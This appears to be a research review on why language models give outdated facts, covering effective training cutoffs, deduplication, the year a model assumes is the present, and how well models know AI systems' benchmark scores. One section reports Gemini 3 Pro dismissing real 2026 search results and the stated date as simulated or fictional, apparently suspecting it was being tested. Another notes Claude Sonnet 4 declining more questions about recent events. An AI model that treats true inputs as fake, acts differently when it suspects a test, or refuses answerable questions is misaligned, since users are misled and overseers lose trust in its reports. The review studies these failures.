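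*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of pages in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl that several developers have used. For a million randomly chosen addresses, the researchers looked up when the Internet Archive first recorded the page. About 92% of the dates fell between 2011 and 2019, and a long tail dated from 10 to 20 years before the crawl. The Archive had only about 65% of C4's addresses, and some pages were older than their dates suggest because the Archive sometimes first records a page many months after it appears.

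Developers often combine several crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the same training collection more than once.

### Finding the effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether this old text affects what models know. They introduced the term "effective cutoff". A single model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources, such as an encyclopedia and a country's tax rules.

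Wikipedia suits this test because it keeps every past version of its articles. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each version's perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If L is the loss from the first section, added up over a text of T tokens, then

perplexity = e^(L/T)

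A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text in a model's training data tends to have a lower perplexity, especially if it appeared there many times. Articles change from month to month, and the version with the lowest perplexity is probably closest to what the model learned.

Cheng and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest, which gave a curve over seven years for each model. The month at the curve's lowest point is the effective cutoff. Some curves stay near their lowest point for a long time, so the date is better read as the middle of a period than as an exact month.

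The method found the correct date where it was already known. Three families of models were trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their curves dipped at that month.

RedPajama, a later open model, best matched Wikipedia versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling the Wikipedia articles. They counted a document as a match if changing at most 20% of it would turn it into one of the monthly versions, and they assigned it to the closest month. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023, so the older text outweighed the one recent copy. Most of these older documents had come from web crawls, and they clustered around the dates where the model's perplexity was lowest.

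Larger models also had this problem. Versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights had the same effective cutoff, as one would expect if the data is the cause.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), using five newer models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, whose training data ended in December 2023. The versions of Wikipedia that best matched the models were from September 2018 to November 2020, three to five years before that cutoff. The researchers treat this gap as an error in estimating when the data ends, and their measure based on verb tense comes much closer to the true date. But the two results are compatible, because a model can be trained on text written in 2023 and still match the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

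### What deduplication misses

Before training, developers usually remove repeated text, a step called deduplication. Anthropic lists it among the cleaning methods it used for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Deduplication should stop old copies from piling up, but Cheng and colleagues found that many remained in open collections.

C4's makers allowed only one copy of any three-sentence passage, yet the collection still contained pairs of documents that shared such a passage and differed only in spacing. Other near-copies differed only in the numbers of their citations. RedPajama's data included exact duplicates. The developers of the model FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites host copies of its articles. FalconRW best matched versions of the articles from around January 2020, although its crawls ran to February 2023.

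Deduplication can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's makers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The developers of the Pythia model later trained a second version on deduplicated data. Deduplication removed the extra copies but left older ones from web crawls, so the second version had an earlier effective cutoff than the first.

For claims about AI, a bigger limitation is that deduplication compares wording. If 53 journalists each write their own sentence about the 3 Wh figure, even a perfect filter would keep all 53.

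### The last months before a cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years, in analyses, reviews and encyclopedia articles. If a developer stops collecting text a month after the event, the collection contains only the first reports.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data ended in September 2022. They built a set of about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and graded the model against the answers for each year. It did best on the answers for 2019. The researchers suspect that the training data contained less about recent years, but they didn't examine it.

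Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) devised a test that needs only the model's answers. They used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these questions by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. The final set has roughly seven questions for every week.

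A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates when the average score changes. It divides the results into periods with similar scores and adds a penalty for each extra division, so it reports a change only when the drop is large or lasting enough. A tested model can have more than one such drop. Pęzik and colleagues also asked each tested model for its own cutoff.

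| Model | Developer's cutoff | Drops found by the test | Cutoff given by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
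| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shows the clearest gap. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff.

The early drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer text. After February 2023 the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, but the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29% to 47%. If a refusal scores zero, the average for the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods, so the whole drop comes from refusals. The model may have had less information about later events, or post-training may have made it more cautious about them.

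More than a dozen models from nine companies had a drop in February 2023, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared source of web data or harder questions from that point on.

Pęzik and colleagues also maintain an online leaderboard with scores for each month. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.40 on events of 2024, then 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. From June its scores were close to zero, although its training data ran to August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell more abruptly, from 1.57 in November 2024 to 0.63 in December, the month before its stated cutoff.

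According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable only to February. Sonnet 4.5 also has a gap between these two dates. They are the same for Claude Fable 5.1, so poor coverage of the final months may be avoidable. The leaderboard's questions end in October 2025, which is too early to check this.

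### From counts to answers

Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 undated documents about the energy used by a chatbot query. They all use the same wording, but 800 say 3 Wh and 200 say 0.3 Wh. If q is the probability that the model gives to the old figure, its average loss on that number is

loss = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q matches the frequency in the text, as in the GPT-3.5 example in the first section, so the model that predicts best gives the old figure 80% of the time. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.50. A model with the opposite preference, giving 0.3 Wh 80% of the time, would be more useful to someone asking today, but its loss would be about 1.33, so training would push it back towards the old figure.

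How a service picks tokens can increase the imbalance. Many services use a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make likely tokens likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the old figure's share from 80% to 94%. A program that always picks the likeliest token would never give the new figure.

The example assumes that every document counts equally, that nothing in the question hints at a date, that the model has learned the frequencies accurately and that later training has not changed them. There is some evidence that models learn such frequencies. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied a simpler case, the choice of verb tense after a year, and found that OLMo 2's probabilities were close to the counts in its training data. But real documents about energy use differ in wording, source and detail, and each of these can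 change the answer.

Source quality matters if the developer repeats documents from better sources. The Pile, for example, includes Wikipedia three times. If the 200 newer documents came from a trusted collection that was also included three times, they would count as 600, and the old figure's share would fall to 57%. The new figure would gain a majority only if each newer document were included more than four times.

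Context can change the odds with less effort. Suppose 120 of the newer documents mention GPT-4o, but only 30 of the older ones do. If a user asks about GPT-4o, only those documents are relevant, so the model should give the new figure 80% of the time. The odds stay the same if the question doesn't name a system.

Later training can also change which answer a model tends to give. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on questions with answers that were correct for 2022, without mentioning the year. They chose questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, to avoid teaching it entirely new facts. On a separate set of questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. This suggests that many of the newer answers were already in the model's weights, but it had been giving older ones.

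### Whether claims about AI follow the same pattern

The Wikipedia results may not apply to claims about AI. Wikipedia's editors update its articles, so most copies elsewhere on the web are outdated. Figures about AI spread largely through news stories, blog posts and papers, which rarely change after publication.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second test on text of this kind, using 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected from the reported cutoff. The models had evidently learned from recent articles roughly as well as from older ones. A model could therefore have learned both the old figure from a 2023 article and the new one from a 2025 article. The problem would then be which figure it gives when the question has no date.

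Van Adrichem and colleagues provide a better comparison. They asked models about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Winter Olympics. As with AI figures, new answers keep replacing old ones, but the old ones remain in published text. After pretraining alone, two OLMo 2 models gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the time, and the share of current answers rose to 25%. These were small models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, so leading models would probably do better.

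People write far more about AI now than they did a few years ago, which should increase the share of documents that give newer figures. In the earlier example, articles used the old figure for 16 months and the new one for eight. At a steady rate of publication, 33% of the articles gave the new figure. If the rate had doubled every year, 49% would have done so.

But the figures also change quickly. Suppose that the amount written about AI per month has doubled every D years for a long time, and that a figure last changed a years before the cutoff. If every writer uses the correct figure at the time, the share of documents with the current one is

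share = 1 − 2^(−a/D)

The current figure appears in most of the documents only if it has been current for longer than the amount of writing about AI takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, a figure that became current six months before the cutoff would appear in 29% of the documents, and one that became current three months before it would appear in 16%. By Google's measure, the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. If that fall was steady, the figure halved about every ten weeks, which is much less time than the writing is likely to take to double. Growth in the writing would do more to raise the current figure's share when that figure stays the same for a year or two.

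Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how old the claims about AI in a training collection are. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI from training data, and the list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. This suggests that models are trained on a great deal of such text, although the list also covered hostile machines in science fiction. These percentages don't show how old the text is. The count by Luccioni and colleagues shows how often journalists repeat one old figure, but it covers a sample of news articles rather than a training collection, and it predates Google's own measurement.

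Such a measurement is feasible for open collections. Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens for copies of Wikipedia articles, and a similar search could count the documents containing each figure, 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh. Only Anthropic could run this search for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the company describes the training data as a "proprietary mix".

Dating the documents would be harder than finding them. A web server can send a "last modified" date along with a page, but Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found one for only about 17% of pages. Many of these dates didn't show how old the text was. Among 7.4 million dated pages collected on two days in September 2023, 53% had a date that matched the moment of the crawl to the second, and 70% were within three seconds of it, probably because many servers generate a page only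 when someone requests it. An article from 2019 about the emissions of five cars could therefore carry a date from 2023.

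## Which year a model takes to be the present

A language model can recall an old figure correctly and still give a wrong answer, because it treats the figure's date as today's. Words such as "latest", "current" and "state of the art" refer to whatever holds when someone uses them, so the correct answer to a question about a current figure depends on when the question is asked. If the question gives no date, the model's answer depends on the date it assumes.

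A model that takes October 2025 to be the present, for example, will give 2.5% as the best score on the Remote Labor Index. That answer was out of date by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

Knowing the right date helps a model even if its training data ended before the newer score, 41.3%, came out. The model can then tell that the 2.5% score is more than a year old, which is a reason to search or to warn the user. If it learned both scores, it can also use the date to choose which one to give.

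### Reading the year from verb tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed present in two ways. The first relies on grammar. A model that has had no post-training, called a base model, will usually continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". For each year y, the researchers added up the model's probabilities for past forms (was, were) and for present and future forms (is, are, will). They then defined

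associative current year = the first y for which p(past) < p(present or future)

Present and future forms count as one category because English often uses one for the other, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average in every model, so ignoring other words loses little.

The second measure, the declarative current year, is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten direct prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for post-trained ones.

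In 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion weights, the associative year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the year the training data ended. It was right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. A version of the prompt that also named a month reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, for which the method gave January 2029.

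The training data of all 13 models ended in either 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of 1.15 years, not much worse than the measure's 0.85. The measure also separates the two groups completely, which is better evidence that it works. The associative years were 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 to 2024 for the newer ones. The shift from past to present tense also appeared with other sentence openings, and in sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

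OLMo 2's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, so van Adrichem and colleagues could trace where the associative year comes from. Between the end of pretraining and the end of midtraining, it rose from 2021 to 2023 in the model with 1 billion weights and from 2022 to 2024 in the one with 7 billion. Post-training barely changed it. The year implied by simple counts of the training data rose similarly between the two stages. It went from 2020 to 2024 when the researchers counted only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the verbs, and from 2017 to 2023 when they counted any sentence that contained both a year and one of the verbs.

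### The comparison with perplexity

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare their measure with the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best. They report that the perplexity method has an average error of 2.71 years on the same 13 models, more than three times the error of their own measure.

The comparison is unfair to the older perplexity method, which dates only one source, Wikipedia, and not the whole training set. Five of the 13 models were trained on the Pile, and the method gives March 2020 for all five. The comparison counts this as six months too early because the Pile's data runs to September 2020, but March 2020 is the correct date for the Pile's copy of Wikipedia.

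Even by the stricter standard, the two methods do about equally well on those five models, with average errors of six months for perplexity and about five months for verb tense. The overall gap between the methods comes from the other eight models, where perplexity is off by about four years and verb tense by just over one. Those models were trained on web crawls containing many old copies of Wikipedia articles, which the perplexity method picks up.

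Verb tense is therefore the better guide to when a model's training data ended, while perplexity is the better guide to how old its version of a particular source is. Dated news articles would allow a fairer comparison of the two methods, since perplexity rose at the right time when Cheng and colleagues tested it on the *New York Times*. However, the articles they used stop in July 2020, and Common Crawl later removed the newspaper from its recent crawls, so that test can't date models whose data ended in 2023.

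### The year a model states

Base models give no consistent answer when asked directly what year it is. After midtraining, OLMo 2 1B gave an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across ten prompts, and the 7B model gave 2016. Both assigned only about 6% probability to the year they gave.

After the first step of post-training, on example instructions and responses, both models instead answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of 50% to 60%. That was also the most common year in the examples.

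To find out what caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this step for the 1B model with altered examples. First they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still gave a consistent year, 2021. Then they kept all the examples and shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, and the stated year moved with it. After a shift of 200 years, the model gave the year as 2223. Learning to follow instructions seems to make the answer consistent, while the dates in the examples largely determine which year the model gives. A developer that reuses old examples could therefore cause a new model to give an outdated year.

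The two years also depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's internal activity at the last token of the year controls verb tense. When they copied its value from one prompt into another with a different year, the tense usually changed to match the first prompt's year. They found nothing comparable for the direct question, and the parts of the network that mattered there varied with the wording.

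### Three attempts to move the year

If a model has two separate notions of the present, updating one may not update the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo 2 1B with three methods: stating the year in the system prompt, fine-tuning on the shifted examples, and editing the weights directly. The table shows the declarative year followed by the associative year for five of their targets. The prompting results are for a model trained with a system prompt stating the year.

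| Target | Prompt | Shifted examples | Edit aimed at declarative year | Edit aimed at associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

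Across 351 targets from 1900 to 2250, the prompt produced the right declarative year 94.6% of the time and the right associative year 1.7% of the time. Without the practice, the declarative year was right 50.7% of the time. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every prompt.

Most of the 351 targets, though, are far from any date a developer would put in a prompt. A real system has to move forward by a year or two. The 2029 row suggests that a prompt can sometimes do this, but the match is only partial. The associative year marks a single crossing point, and the researchers also scored how well the tenses fitted the target across all years, with 0 as a perfect score. The prompted model scored 0.91 for 2029, while the weight edit aimed at the associative year scored 0.09.

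Fine-tuning on shifted examples hit the associative target exactly in only one of eight models. It was better at moving the associative year forwards than backwards. Targets of 2041 and 2058 moved it to 2040 and 2050, while all four targets before 2020 left it at 2020. Weight edits aimed at the declarative year hit their target exactly, and those aimed at the associative year came within six years, but neither edit carried over to the other kind of year.

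The researchers also tried prompts on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, gave the right declarative year every time and the right associative year for 53.3% of targets. No other model in this group passed 40% on the associative year, and larger models were not reliably better. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models, and given the Qwen result, some of them might do much better than OLMo 2.

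### A deployed model that disputed the date

Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Gemini's hypothetical present* (February 12, 2026) describes this kind of problem in a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Kaufman used the model at work and read the reasoning it displayed before its answers. The model's input contained the correct date, and it could search the web.

When Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered in its reasoning whether the date came from a "miscalibrated system clock" or whether the user wanted predictions. In reply to a question about the US vice president, it classed the search results as "almost certainly simulated". It then cited the date in the prompt, which was meant to correct its assumption about the present, as further evidence that the situation was fictional.

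Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable. When asked who led the Department of War, it named Pete Hegseth, although its reasoning had treated news from 2026 as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. Kaufman complained mainly about the time and tokens the model spent on such scenarios.

Kaufman thought Gemini took the year to be 2024. That fits the leaderboard described in the previous section, where Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of news dropped sharply for events from December 2024 onward.

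Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had described a similar case in November 2025, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. Blair asked Gemini to edit an issue that mentioned GPT-5, a real OpenAI model. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote that it couldn't verify GPT-5's scores and would treat the text as an "imagined future". According to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a roundup of reactions to the model, the edits contained no hint of this.

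The roundup also quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used an early version of Gemini 3 that openly disputed the date. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it argued that they were AI-generated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on web search and suspected that the system prompt was out of date. Once the model could search, it accepted the date.

A wrong assumed year may be only part of the explanation. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many tests that it tends to think it is being tested everywhere. A model that suspects a test might doubt a date it would otherwise accept.

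### Consequences for figures about AI

The verb-tense results suggest that if a model is told that it is December 2026, it could repeat that date correctly and still give figures about AI as if its training year were the present. This is an inference, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested verb tenses and stated years, not whether a date in the prompt changes which facts a model gives.

Training moved Llama 2's answers towards 2022, even on questions it had not practised. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model towards 2010 in the same way, its score on the answers for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times the original. This is some evidence that the model's answers depend on a shared sense of the present, since many of them can apparently move together.

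But results from OLMo 2 itself suggest that a model does not assume a single present year. Judged by verb tense, its base models took the present to be 2023 or 2024, but the same models mostly gave outdated answers about the most recent Olympics and similar events. Tense also did not follow the dates of named events. The models still preferred the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The associative year may reflect little more than which verbs usually follow which year numbers.

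The closest direct test concerns Vietnamese geography. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of places. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the change, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of old addresses.

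In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses, failing to connect the new fact with the date even though they had both. But seven of eight models stopped giving only the old province when they could reason first and the question itself began with "as of" and the date.

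These results fit the inference, but they have a simpler explanation. Decades of text place each address in its old province, so models may give the old answer only because it appears more often, without assuming anything about the year. The effect also varies widely between subjects. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues on officeholders. In only 4% to 10% of cases in that work, four base models preferred the previous holder to a successor they also knew.

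Figures about AI may be harder to update than facts about reforms or elections, which have a date on which one answer replaces another. The energy used by a chatbot query changes without any announcement. Small errors in the assumed date also matter more. A model that is 0.85 years behind will usually still be right about who hosted the last Winter Olympics. But Google's figure for the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and if that fall was steady, the same model would give a value about 20 times too high.

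## How well models know the performance of AI systems

A language model can know that one AI system is stronger than another without knowing how well either works. For example, a model might correctly rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-4o and GPT-4o below GPT-5.5, but still think that the best agents complete about 2.5% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, as they did in October 2025. Outdated figures about AI are mostly errors about absolute performance, but the most thorough test of what models know about named systems mainly measures whether models rank those systems correctly.

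### Guessing accuracy from a name

The test grew out of a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference to predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes an entry that begins by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate what fraction of a benchmark's questions a system gets right. The prompt gives the system's name, developer, release date and settings, and up to eight sample questions from the benchmark. It also contains eight worked examples, each pairing some questions and a system with the accuracy the system achieved. Claude sees no results from the benchmark it is asked about, unless that benchmark is one of the eight that supply the examples.

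The researchers gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. They then took pairs of systems tested on the same benchmark and checked whether the system that a model gave the higher estimate had also scored higher. All the systems came out before the three models' training cutoffs. Over 4,181 pairs, the models were right 77% to 80% of the time. Always picking the newer system is right 64% of the time, and guessing at random is right 50% of the time. Benchmarks with many systems account for most of the pairs. When every benchmark has equal weight, the models are right 71% to 75% of the time, and picking the newer system is right 63% of the time.

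Nearly all of this knowledge depends on seeing the system's name. In a larger set of cases, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when it saw only the names and the sample questions, and 82.0% when it saw the full descriptions. When it couldn't see the name, developer or release date, its estimates were almost as inaccurate as answering 50% every time.

The names of AI systems contain clues to their performance, such as a version number or the word "mini". Shan and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the version, the number of weights, words like "mini" and "pro", the developer and the release date. It ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly, 7 percentage points fewer than Claude, even though it could use other systems' scores, which Claude was not given. Claude evidently has some information about these systems beyond what their names suggest.

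Claude may simply remember some of the scores, since the benchmarks were public before its training data ended in June 2026. Telling Claude the name of the benchmark barely improved its estimates, but it might already have recognized the benchmark from the sample questions.

Claude was much worse at judging how difficult questions were than how accurate systems were. On four of five large benchmarks, its accuracy estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences in accuracy between systems, while its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

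### What the share known in advance leaves out

Shan and colleagues also calculate how much of the difference between systems a language model can predict before anyone tests them:

K = 1 − Var(e) ÷ (r × Var(a))

Here a is a system's true accuracy, e is the error in Claude's estimate after subtracting the average error for that benchmark, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The factor r is a reliability score that compares the accuracies from two halves of the questions and corrects for the luck of using a limited number of them. K is about zero if the errors vary as much as the true accuracies do, and 1 if every estimate is off by the same amount.

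On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, K ranged from 50% to 89%. The researchers chose the minimum of 25 after a first look at the results, and they don't use K to rank benchmarks.

Subtracting the average error removes the information needed to tell whether a model underestimates AI's abilities. The table gives two sets of made-up estimates for four systems, assuming enough questions that r is 1. It also gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

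| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Pairs in the right order | K | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | | | |
| Estimates A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 6 of 6 | 100% | 20 points |
| Estimates B | 60% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 4 of 6 | 20% | 10 points |

Estimates A rank the systems perfectly and have a perfect K, but they put every system 20 points too low. Estimates B confuse neighbouring systems but are right on average, so they are more useful to someone who wants to know what AI can do. A model whose knowledge of the field is a year old could produce estimates like A and pass both tests of order.

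### Systems released after the cutoff

Shan and colleagues compared how well models order systems released before their training cutoffs with how well they order systems released after. They used two sets of results, one from their own benchmarks and one from a public table of scores kept by Epoch AI. The numbers below are the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly minus the percentage ordered correctly by release date alone.

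| Model | Results and weighting | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Own benchmarks, each pair counts once | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own benchmarks, each pair counts once | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own benchmarks, each benchmark counts once | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, neutral system prompt | Epoch AI table, each benchmark counts once | +16 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default system prompt | Epoch AI table, each benchmark counts once | +14 | +10 |
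| GPT-6.2 Sol, default system prompt | Epoch AI table, each benchmark counts once | +10 | +7 |

Every model did worse relative to the release-date order. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, went from 21 points above that order to 4 points below it, though the fall is smaller when each pair counts once. Opus 5.5 kept about half of its advantage, but its test was easier because the systems were released closer to its cutoff. Epoch AI's table ran to November 2026, at most about five months after Opus's cutoff, while some of the systems GPT-4.1 was tested on were probably released well over a year after its cutoff.

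Opus's remaining advantage came from comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems with those of other developers. Within either group, Opus did no better than the release date. It might have achieved this result by knowing the developers' past records, without knowing anything about the new systems.

Part of the fall occurs because newer systems are harder to order from their names, developers and dates, regardless of what the models had read. The regression on name features uses no language model, yet its accuracy on Epoch AI's table fell about as much as Opus's did from older to newer systems. Opus was only 3 points better than the regression on the newer systems, a difference that could be due to chance. This control covers Epoch AI's table but not the benchmarks used for GPT-4.1, so it can't show how much of GPT-4.1's larger fall has the same cause.

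The newer systems still differ in predictable ways. Ranking them by their published scores on other benchmarks, which the language models didn't see, puts 83% of the pairs in the right order. This agrees with earlier work by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who predicted the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks without using a language model to make the forecasts. Predictions based on a model's release date had an average error of 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.080 for predictions based on ratings from users who compared chatbots' answers, and to 0.068 for those based on the model's results on the other benchmarks. A language model that could read even a few current results would probably order new systems far better than one that knows only their names.

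Opus also had difficulty with new benchmarks. On eight published after its cutoff, it ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than sorting by release date did, a difference that could again be due to chance.

### What models know about level

The RMSE does depend on the level of the estimates. Its square equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, so estimates that are all too low score poorly even if their order is perfect.

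By this measure, Claude knows something about systems from before its cutoff. On 400 cases that Shan and colleagues collected after building their entry, its estimates had an RMSE of 0.13, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. They also calculated how many graded answers from a system would be as informative as Claude's estimate. If a system gets k of n questions right, a simple estimate of its accuracy is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), and this becomes as good as Claude's after eight answers. On the competition's own benchmarks, the RMSE was 0.17 against 0.20, equivalent to about four answers, with an uncertainty range of zero to ten.

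These results probably overstate how well Claude knows the general level of AI performance on its own, because the prompt includes eight worked examples that give the accuracies of real systems. People who ask a chatbot how good AI agents are don't provide such examples.

For newer systems there is only a pilot with 13 cases, all released in June 2026 or later. Claude's RMSE was 0.30, hardly better than the 0.32 from always answering 50%. We would expect this if Claude no longer knew the general level of AI performance, but 13 cases are very few, and RMSE doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. The average error, which the formula for K subtracts, would show whether Claude underrates new systems.

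A system's benchmark score also depends on the set-up. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a few basic tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and it solved about 33%. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. A language model that had learned only one of these scores could give it for the other set-up and be off by about 29 points, even with the right model and benchmark. The set-up matters less for ranking systems, as long as the same testers used the same set-up for every system.

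### Expected progress

A model that underestimates the field should also predict that new achievements will come later than they do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and asked six models to predict the month in which many of them would appear. Without search, on results from after each model's cutoff, every model typically guessed too late, with a median error of 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 for GPT-4o.

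However, the delay may be a poor measure of how outdated a model's knowledge is. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o have the oldest training data of the six models, with cutoffs only two months apart, yet they had the smallest and largest delays.

The researchers included only results that had happened by March 2026, which also makes forecasts look late. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any month of the next two years, so that a sensible single guess is 12 months from now. If researchers stop collecting after six months, they will include the event only if it happened within those six months, after three months on average, and the guess will look nine months late on average.

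Models scored higher on AI than on the other sciences. The score for a date is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer earns 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.47 on AI and 0.19 on biology. A model that missed every date by about seven and a half months would earn the first score, and one that missed every date by more than 16 months would earn the second.

Questions about the future avoid the problem of collecting only what has already happened. Wu and colleagues told the models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. All of them picked a date later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. This is only one question, but the error is consistent with models underestimating AI progress.

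Because that prompt stated the current record, the mistake was about the speed of progress and not its starting point. Another set of forecasts suggests that the starting point also matters a lot. The prompt for these forecasts included the April 2026 record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which was 56.8% without tools. Given this starting point, GPT-4o predicted 62% for October 2026 and GPT-5.4 predicted 63%, although GPT-4o's training data is nearly two years older.

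People have made similar mistakes even with current news. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on two hard benchmarks. The forecasters did so again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts were even further off. So a model could learn to expect slow progress even from text that was up to date when it was written.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison on 100 AI results, people did better than GPT-4o when both had the same background material, scoring 0.65 on dates against 0.54. But the people took part after many of the results had appeared. They skipped any they recognised, but still had a general sense of how far AI had come by then. GPT-4o could not have had this, because its data was from 2023.

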